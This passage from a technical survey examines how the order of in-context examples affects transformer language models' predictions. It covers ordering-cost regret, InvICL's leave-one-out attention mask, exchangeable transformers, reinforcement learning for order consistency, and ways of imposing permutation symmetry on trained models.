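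*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to a single question, without assuming exchangeability. If the property holds, the predictions settle towards a limit, and the spread of possible limits measures the model's uncertainty.

### How much does an arbitrary order cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors and ask how much accuracy this costs. They measure the cost as regret, here the extra log loss compared with the Bayes predictor. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of these predictions over orders. Then

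$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J.$$

The left side is the average regret of using a single order. The first term on the right is the regret after averaging the predictions over all orders. $J$ is the ordering cost, which is never negative and is zero only if order doesn't affect the probabilities. Wakayama and Suzuki's identity for squared error splits the loss in the same way.

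Suppose the Bayes predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3, and a model gives 0.75 for one order of the tosses and 0.55 for the other. The model's regrets are 0.025 and 0.041 bits, with a mean of 0.033. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.65, which has a regret of 0.001 bits. The other 0.032 bits, nearly all of the mean regret, are due to the model's sensitivity to order.

Chlon and colleagues measured such divergences for two Qwen2.5 models on sequences of coin tosses and of four random symbols. These are the results in bits, after they mixed in a small uniform probability to avoid infinite losses:

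| Task | Model | Single order, 256 examples | Averaged over orders, 256 examples | Averaged over orders, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 7B | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Coin | 14B | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Four symbols | 7B | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.116 |
| Four symbols | 14B | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.132 |

The averaged figures measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to the Bayes predictor, so we can't get $J$ by subtracting them. Still, they suggest that most of the regret on long prompts comes from the order of the examples. On short prompts with four symbols, even the averaged predictions are much further from the Bayes predictor.

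Predictions can also depend on example order even when regret is low. Chlon and colleagues prove a bound on how far predictions can vary between orders for a given average regret. At 0.011 bits, the bound allows a typical difference of 12 percentage points between the predictions for two orders.

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the measured variation was much smaller. With eight examples, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the right answer had an average standard deviation of 1.6 points across orders. Averaging over 16 orders reduced the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and left accuracy practically unchanged. When the model answered questions from pieces of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging reduced the log loss by 0.104 nats per token (about 0.15 bits). For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was only a tenth as large. The effect of order therefore depends heavily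 on the task and the model.

Chlon and colleagues also tested where the sensitivity to order comes from. Without retraining Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the position codes at the beginning of every example, so the codes no longer showed which example came first. On coin-type prediction, the variance between orders fell by a factor of 21, but the predictions became slightly worse, with log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

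The codes clearly contribute a large share of the order effect in this model. Chlon and colleagues attribute the failure of exchangeability to the codes rather than the architecture, citing small transformers they trained from scratch that showed no order effect beyond rounding error when the codes were removed. But without codes, the way those transformers pooled tokens was permutation invariant, so the result was guaranteed. A causal language model's mask also makes it sensitive to order, and the experiment could not be used to measure that effect.

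The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Falck and colleagues have shown that the models they tested are not exact Bayesian predictors, and Chlon and colleagues agree. Chlon and colleagues show that two later models come close to the Bayes predictor on simple sequences with many examples. That is a modest finding by itself, because with 256 tosses even the raw frequency of heads is close to the Bayesian answer. Short sequences are more informative. After four heads, the raw frequency gives tails a probability of zero, and the models' averaged predictions were closer to the Bayes predictor than to this rule. They were about as close to a rule that adds one to each count, which is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior. MMLU has no known Bayes predictor, so Chlon and colleagues can estimate how much averaging over orders helps there, but not how Bayesian the averaged predictions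 are.

### A causal model that nearly ignores order

Language models learn from text, where order usually matters. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) instead trained a small GPT-2-style transformer with a full causal mask and rotary position codes on exchangeable data. Each prompt contained 20 auxiliary datasets of 50 points, followed by examples of a new task. The auxiliary tasks came from the same prior as the new one, so the model could use them to infer the prior.

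For logistic regression with eight inputs and 20 examples of the new task, researchers made ten shuffled versions of each of 60 prompts, changing either the order of the datasets or the order of the points within them. The average divergence between the predictions for two versions was 0.0002 when the datasets were reordered and 0.0001 when the points were. At that size, the predicted probabilities differ by no more than about one percentage point on average. The model's predictions diverged from a near-exact Bayesian calculation by 0.005, at least 25 times as much, so order contributed very little to the model's remaining error.

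Panwar and colleagues found that a masked model matched the Bayes predictor, which suggested that training could largely remove order effects. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this directly by shuffling the examples. A causal mask and position codes therefore allow order sensitivity but do not make it inevitable. The large order effects in language models must also depend on what those models learned from their training data, which seldom consists of examples in random order.

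## Does symmetry make in-context learning better?

Zhu and colleagues' transformer learned to nearly ignore the order of its examples, although nothing in its architecture required it to. The usual reason for building the symmetry in anyway is inductive bias, which is a model's tendency towards some answers over others when the data allow several. If every training prompt puts *maison* before *chat*, the data don't determine what the model should do when *chat* comes first. A permutation-invariant model has to give the same answer in both orders, which other models don't have to do.

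Invariance can come from the architecture, as with the rows in tabular foundation models, or from training on exchangeable data, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. One can also impose it on a trained model by changing the mask and position codes or by averaging predictions over several orders. These methods have different benefits and drawbacks.

### Fewer answers to learn

Suppose a prompt consists of ten coin tosses, and a model has to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each possible prompt. There are 1,024 possible sequences, each with its own answer to learn. If order doesn't matter, the answer depends only on the number of heads, so there are only 11 answers to learn. One training prompt with three heads then determines the answer for all 120 sequences with three heads.

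The reduction here is about 93-fold, far below the 3.6 million ways to order ten items, because swapping two heads leaves the sequence unchanged. It comes closer to the number of possible orders when most of the items are different. Three items drawn from a list of 100, with repeats allowed, give 1,000,000 ordered prompts and 171,700 unordered ones, a ratio of 5.8, just under the six possible orders.

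*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves a similar result for kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. With $n$ training samples, the error bound for an invariant kernel behaves as if there were $n/\nu$ samples, where $\nu$ is at most 1. As $n$ grows, $\nu$ approaches $1/|G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the symmetry group. For prompts with eight examples, $|G|$ is 8!, or 40,320. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) extends the analysis to infinite groups, such as rotations of the input space.

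These theorems assume that the right answer is invariant, and the full gain appears only in the limit of many samples. Here, each sample is a whole prompt, so the symmetry can reduce the number of prompts needed in pretraining but not the number of examples the Bayes predictor needs within a prompt.

### What very wide transformers favour

A transformer with position codes can represent functions that depend on order, but those functions may be harder for it to learn. Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, argue that transformers are biased toward permutation-symmetric functions. They study a single transformer block as its width and number of heads go to infinity. They assume that the position codes start as independent random vectors, that training uses gradient descent with added noise and weight decay, and that the data distribution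 is symmetric.

In this limit, training amounts to Bayesian inference with a fixed Gaussian process as the prior. The prior splits the target function into components, and after $N$ training samples the network has learned a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2/N}$$

of a component, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the network favours that component. Learning it takes about $\sigma^2/\lambda$ samples.

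Symmetry limits $\lambda$ through a budget. The values of $\lambda$ for all components add up to about 1, and components that reordering turns into one another must have equal values. A function of the number of heads stays the same under every reordering, so it need not share its value with any other. A function that compares the third token with the average becomes one about the seventh token when those two tokens swap places, so all such functions have to share. For 100 tokens with two possible values each, the limits are:

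| What the function depends on | Components that share | Largest possible $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads only | 1 | 1 |
| Which position holds a token | 99 | 0.010 |
| Which two positions hold a pair of tokens | 4,850 | 0.0002 |

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a function in the last row therefore needs at least about 4,850 samples. The first row does not guarantee that a symmetric function needs few samples, because its $\lambda$ can be small for other reasons.

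Lavie and colleagues found that their predictions also fit wide but finite networks. They report an approximate permutation symmetry in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which suggests that the theory could be relevant to language. However, the theory concerns individual tokens, and language models need to keep the words of each example in order. It also covers only one block, so it doesn't account for the order bias that builds up over several masked layers.

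### Symmetric data can confine training

Symmetry in the data also restricts the path of training. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, study tasks such as recalling which token followed another earlier in the prompt. Consistently renaming the tokens or moving the pairs to different positions doesn't change such a task. The expected gradient therefore has no bias toward any token name.

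If the weights start in a certain low-dimensional set, gradient descent on the expected loss provably keeps them there. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, 28 numbers describe this set, and only four of them grow much in training. Three form an induction head, and the fourth stores which tokens usually appear together.

Both solutions respect the symmetry, so which one the model learns depends on the data. Memorisation usually develops first and then removes most of the training signal for the induction head. The fraction that remains is $f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$, where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the induction head keeps 19% of its gradient. Repeating the relevant pair in the prompt strengthens the gradient again.

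The proof relies on simplifications such as fixed value matrices, and it doesn't show that weights that start outside the set move towards it, although they did in the experiments. Musat and colleagues don't consider reordering the examples, but a similar argument applies to a transformer without a causal mask. If the examples are exchangeable and all slots start with the same position code, the expected gradient is the same for every slot's code, so the codes stay equal. The argument fails with a causal mask, which treats the slots differently from the start.

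### Perceptrons learn in context too

The averaging network DeepOSets does without attention but keeps the symmetry. A multilayer perceptron that reads the whole prompt as one long vector has neither. Its first layer computes

$$W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + \dots + W_n z_n,$$

with a separate matrix for each slot, so swapping two examples changes the result unless their matrices happen to be equal.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context*, trained such perceptrons on linear regression with eight inputs and new weights for every prompt, and compared them with transformers and MLP-Mixers. MLP-Mixers alternate between perceptrons that act across the tokens and perceptrons that act within each token. Transformers did slightly better when total training compute was small, but with enough compute all three came close to ridge regression with the best penalty, which is the Bayes predictor for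 this task. That predictor ignores the order of the examples, so the perceptrons must have learned to nearly ignore it too.

On prompts with more than 64 examples, the plain perceptron did no better than always answering zero. This fits the idea that a model without permutation symmetry has to learn the same rule separately for every position. But the Mixer also has different weights for different positions, and it stayed near the optimum on very long prompts, so full permutation symmetry is evidently not necessary for long contexts.

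On a classification task with eight labelled points per prompt, perceptrons reached a lower loss than transformers at small compute budgets. They also needed less compute on tests of relational reasoning, such as finding the point that doesn't belong with the others. Tong and Pehlevan say their results support the view that "less inductive bias is better". But the tasks were small and synthetic, and a suitable bias can prevent problems like the perceptron's trouble with long regression prompts.

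### The variety of tasks selects the algorithm

Even exact invariance leaves the choice of algorithm open. Suppose that pretraining used only two linear functions, with weights 1 and 3, and the prompt now comes from a new function with weight 2.2. The Bayes predictor for the training tasks averages 1 and 3 according to how well each fits the examples. Ridge regression allows any weight. If every example has the input 1 and the label 2.2, and both methods assume a noise variance of 0.25, their estimates are:

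| Examples | Average over the training tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

Both methods give the same result whatever the order of the examples. But as the number of examples grows, the first method assigns more confidence to the wrong weight, while ridge regression approaches the right one.

Panwar and colleagues found that the number of different tasks in pretraining determines which of these a transformer resembles. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning* (2023) reports the same pattern and puts the threshold for small transformers at roughly $2^{11.5}$, or about 2,900 weight vectors. Above that threshold, the transformers learned much as they would with an unlimited number of tasks. The learning curves for a given number of tasks were similar whether training lasted 500,000 steps or 2 million.

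The models above the threshold were no longer the best predictors for their own training distribution, and this departure let them solve new tasks. Tong and Pehlevan saw the same transition in perceptrons and Mixers, though transformers switched at a somewhat smaller number of tasks. So the transition doesn't depend on attention or on a built-in symmetry over the examples.

### Which examples may attend to which?

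The practical question for language models is whether a different attention mask would improve in-context learning. Fang and colleagues compare a causal mask with full attention among the examples and with encoding each example separately, which they call a bag of examples. Methods that encode examples separately include Batch-ICL and parallel context windows, which were originally a way to handle longer inputs. Batch-ICL runs the model once for each example, with the query after it, and combines the vectors that an intermediate layer computes at the last token. It then inserts the result into a run on the query alone.

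Every mask except the causal one can make the prediction invariant to the order of the examples, provided that the position codes don't reveal that order. Fang and colleagues argue that a good design needs two further properties. The model should be able to use the other examples when it processes each one, and it should predict each example's label without access to that label. The second property lets each example serve as a practice question during training, because a model with access to the label could copy it and learn nothing from the question.

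No single mask over the examples satisfies all three conditions. An invariant mask must treat every pair of examples alike, so either all the examples attend to one another or none do. If examples A and B attend to each other, A's label can pass to B in one layer and back to A in the next. The only invariant mask that prevents this encodes each example separately, so no example's encoding can use information from the others.

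### InvICL's leave-one-out mask

Fang and colleagues get around the problem by including the examples twice. For examples A, B and C, their method, InvICL, works as follows:

1. The input contains A, B and C, then A, B and C again, then the query.
2. In the first copy, each example attends only to itself.
3. In the second copy, A attends to itself and to the first copies of B and C, but not to the first copy of A. B and C follow the same rule.
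4. The query attends to the second copies.

Because the first copy of B never receives information from A, it can't pass A's label back to the second copy of A. Position codes restart for every example, as in Chlon and colleagues' test, and the words within an example keep their order.

With $n$ examples, InvICL has $n^2 + 2n + 1$ connections between examples, compared with $n^2 + 1$ for full attention and about half that for a causal mask. A prediction took 22.0 milliseconds with InvICL and 21.9 with a causal mask. Doubling the input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised memory use by 14%.

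To test the designs on language, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a collection of 142 tasks, including question answering and text classification, with eight examples per prompt. These are the average scores over seven combinations of training and test tasks:

| Design | All test tasks | Tasks from unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Full attention | 39.4 | 40.1 |
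| Parallel context windows | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| Batch-ICL | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |

On all test tasks, InvICL's lead over the causal mask is smaller than the variation between runs. Its 4.8-point lead in unseen domains is more impressive, but most of it comes from two of the seven combinations. That lead also shrank in larger models, to 0.6 points in GPT-Neo and 1.9 in Pythia, each with close to 3 billion weights.

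One might suspect that InvICL benefits simply from reading the examples twice. On one of the combinations, repeating the input raised the causal model's score from 43.4 to 43.8, while InvICL scored 45.1. Removing parts of the method was also informative:

| Model | Score | Predictions that change when examples are shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 43.4 | 25% |
| Causal, with restarted position codes | 38.4 | 30% |
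| InvICL's mask, with ordinary codes | 44.8 | 10% |
| InvICL | 45.1 | 0% |

Restarting the codes alone made the model less accurate and slightly more sensitive to order. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the mask.

InvICL's advantage was clearer on linear regression. It learned the task much sooner than the other designs and had the lowest error on prompts longer than the 40 examples used in training. On decision trees, the causal model was better on short prompts and fell behind only on longer ones.

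### Why did the simpler designs do worse?

The weakness of separate encoding is easiest to see in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which relies on each layer updating the examples' labels. If the examples can't attend to one another, their labels never change and every layer repeats the first gradient descent step.

For the earlier examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ with the query input 3, repeating the first step ten times gives a prediction of 15, whereas ten real steps of gradient descent gave 5.66, close to the right answer of 6. Fang and colleagues argue that InvICL stays close to gradient descent, apart from a correction proportional to the square of the step size. In language, encoding the examples separately also prevents the model from using a clear example to interpret an ambiguous one. Bakalova and colleagues found that this use of other examples matters in Gemma-2.

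Batch-ICL also has the disadvantage of passing everything through one vector, which can lose the information about which label belonged to which input. Its low score may be partly due to the setup, because Fang and colleagues took the vector from layer 15 without looking for the best layer in GPT-2.

Leaked labels plausibly explain why full attention did worse in the regression experiments, where the training loss covered every example. But in the language experiments the loss covered only the query's label, so the model wasn't trained to predict the example labels it could see. Full attention may have done worse there because it lets an input's words draw on the label that follows them. GPT-2 never did this in pretraining, and a short fine-tuning may not have been enough for it to adapt. Ding and colleagues found full attention more accurate than a causal mask when they trained transformers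 for regression, so which one is more accurate depends on the training.

### Exchangeable transformers and their rivals

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) compares changing the architecture with changing the training. Its exchangeable transformer has no positional encodings and joins each input and its label into one token. For each prediction, it adds a token that contains the input and a zero in place of the label. This token attends to itself and to the earlier labelled examples.

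One competing method is to train an ordinary GPT-2 on shuffled copies of the data. Shuffling can help when the same sequences recur, but it adds nothing if every training sequence is a fresh draw from an exchangeable source, because the examples already come in random order. The other method turns the martingale test into part of training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the forecast for the next item differs from the forecast for the item after it.

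On linear regression with Gaussian noise, the exchangeable transformer did far better than the two models it was compared with. It worked well on much longer sequences even when trained on sequences of only eight examples. It had 0.2 million weights, compared with GPT-2's 9 million. Removing GPT-2's position codes also helped a lot. The exchangeable transformer was less accurate on high-dimensional inputs. When training sequences had eight examples, the divergence between its posterior and the exact one was 0.08 for one-dimensional inputs and 6.19 for eight-dimensional inputs. With 128 examples, these figures fell to 0.02 and 0.19.

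The comparison doesn't isolate the value of symmetry. The exchangeable transformer receives each input already joined to its label, while GPT-2 has to learn to match them. The exchangeable transformer's labelled tokens also attend only to earlier ones, so with more than one layer its predictions can still depend on the order of the examples.

Mittal and colleagues, including Namkoong, were more sceptical in a later paper. They distinguished invariance from exchangeability, and in their synthetic tests, masks that enforced invariance required more computation and performed worse than an ordinary causal mask.

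### Rewarding correct answers in every order

Training on shuffled prompts can lower accuracy when the model is already a capable language model. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on five datasets, using either the original prompts or eight shuffled versions of each. They measured consistency as the share of orders that produce the model's most common answer. Shuffling raised consistency in 12 of the 15 cases but lowered accuracy in 14. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 33.8%. Part of the loss may be overfitting, since the model saw each correct answer eight times as often.

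Chu and colleagues propose reinforcement learning instead, in which the model answers each question under eight orders and training reinforces the better answers. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar R$ the average over the eight orders of the same question, and $b$ the average over all questions in the batch. An answer's credit is

$$\alpha\,(\bar R - b) + (1 - \alpha)(R - \bar R),$$

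which they then rescale across the batch. The first part is meant to reward questions that the model gets right in every order, and the second rewards individual correct answers.

This method improved accuracy in all 15 cases and consistency in 14. The gains were mostly small. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy rose by 0.4 points and its consistency by 0.6, and the largest gain in accuracy was 3.8 points.

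The formula suggests a simpler explanation for these gains than a reward for consistency. Chu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and at that value $\bar R$ cancels out, leaving

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R - b).$$

Suppose the model answers one question correctly in all four orders and another in only one. The batch average is 0.625, and every correct answer gets a credit of 0.19, whichever question it belongs to, so there is no extra credit for consistency. Only a larger $\alpha$ would favour answers that are correct in every order.

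The standard of comparison does change. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provides no training signal. Comparing each answer with the whole batch restores that signal. Rewarding correct answers under many orders can then raise consistency indirectly, because a model that is right in every order is also consistent.

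### Imposing symmetry on a finished model

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, changed the masks and position codes of three models that take both images and text, without retraining them. They reordered answer options, images, worked examples, or the image and the question. Each reordered unit started at the same position code and could not attend to the others, much as in separate encoding. The share of questions that got the same answer in every order rose in all 24 combinations of model and test, but average accuracy fell in 18 of them.

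The loss was especially clear when the units depended on each other. On questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 56.5% when attention between the image and the question was blocked. It was 79.9% when they could attend to each other in both directions, which is also symmetric. A symmetric design therefore doesn't have to isolate the units, and isolating them can reduce accuracy more than the symmetry itself does.

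To recover lost accuracy, Cheng and colleagues trained the modified model's attention layers to reproduce the original model's answer probabilities. Averaged over all orders of the examples, accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning of the modified model.

In their experiments, one modified model still changed some of its answers when the options were reordered, keeping the same answer on only 93% of 75 questions. The changes came from rounding in the 16-bit number format, which can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In this format, adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two ones first gives 258. With 32-bit numbers, the model kept the same answer on all 75 questions.

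### When order carries meaning

All these methods assume that the order of the examples is irrelevant. If it isn't, forcing the model to be invariant removes information it needs. Suppose half of all prompts contain the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and continue with 5, while the other half contain 4, 3, 2, 1 and continue with 0. An invariant model has to give the same answer to both. Its best choice is 2.5, with a squared error of 6.25, while a model that uses the order can predict both exactly. Averaging over orders doesn't help either, because its guarantee requires all orders to be equally likely.

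Chlon and colleagues found that hiding the order of the examples hurt a language model's performance when the first example had a special meaning. InvICL's tests could not have shown this effect because they used tasks whose examples are interchangeable.

The choice of which units to treat as exchangeable also matters. Ye and Namkoong expect question-and-answer pairs to be exchangeable, but not the tokens within them. If a prompt contains several conversations, their order may be irrelevant even though the order of the turns within each one is essential. An invariant design should then treat each conversation as a unit and keep its turns in order.

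When order matters only because it stands for another quantity, such as time, the prompt can state that quantity directly. In the case above, each example could include its time as an input. The rising prompt would contain the pairs $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,4)$, and the falling prompt would contain $(1,4)$, $(2,3)$, $(3,2)$ and $(4,1)$. Least squares can fit a straight line to each set of points from pooled sums, so the order of the pairs doesn't affect the result. At time 5, the line gives 5 for the rising prompt and 0 for the falling prompt.
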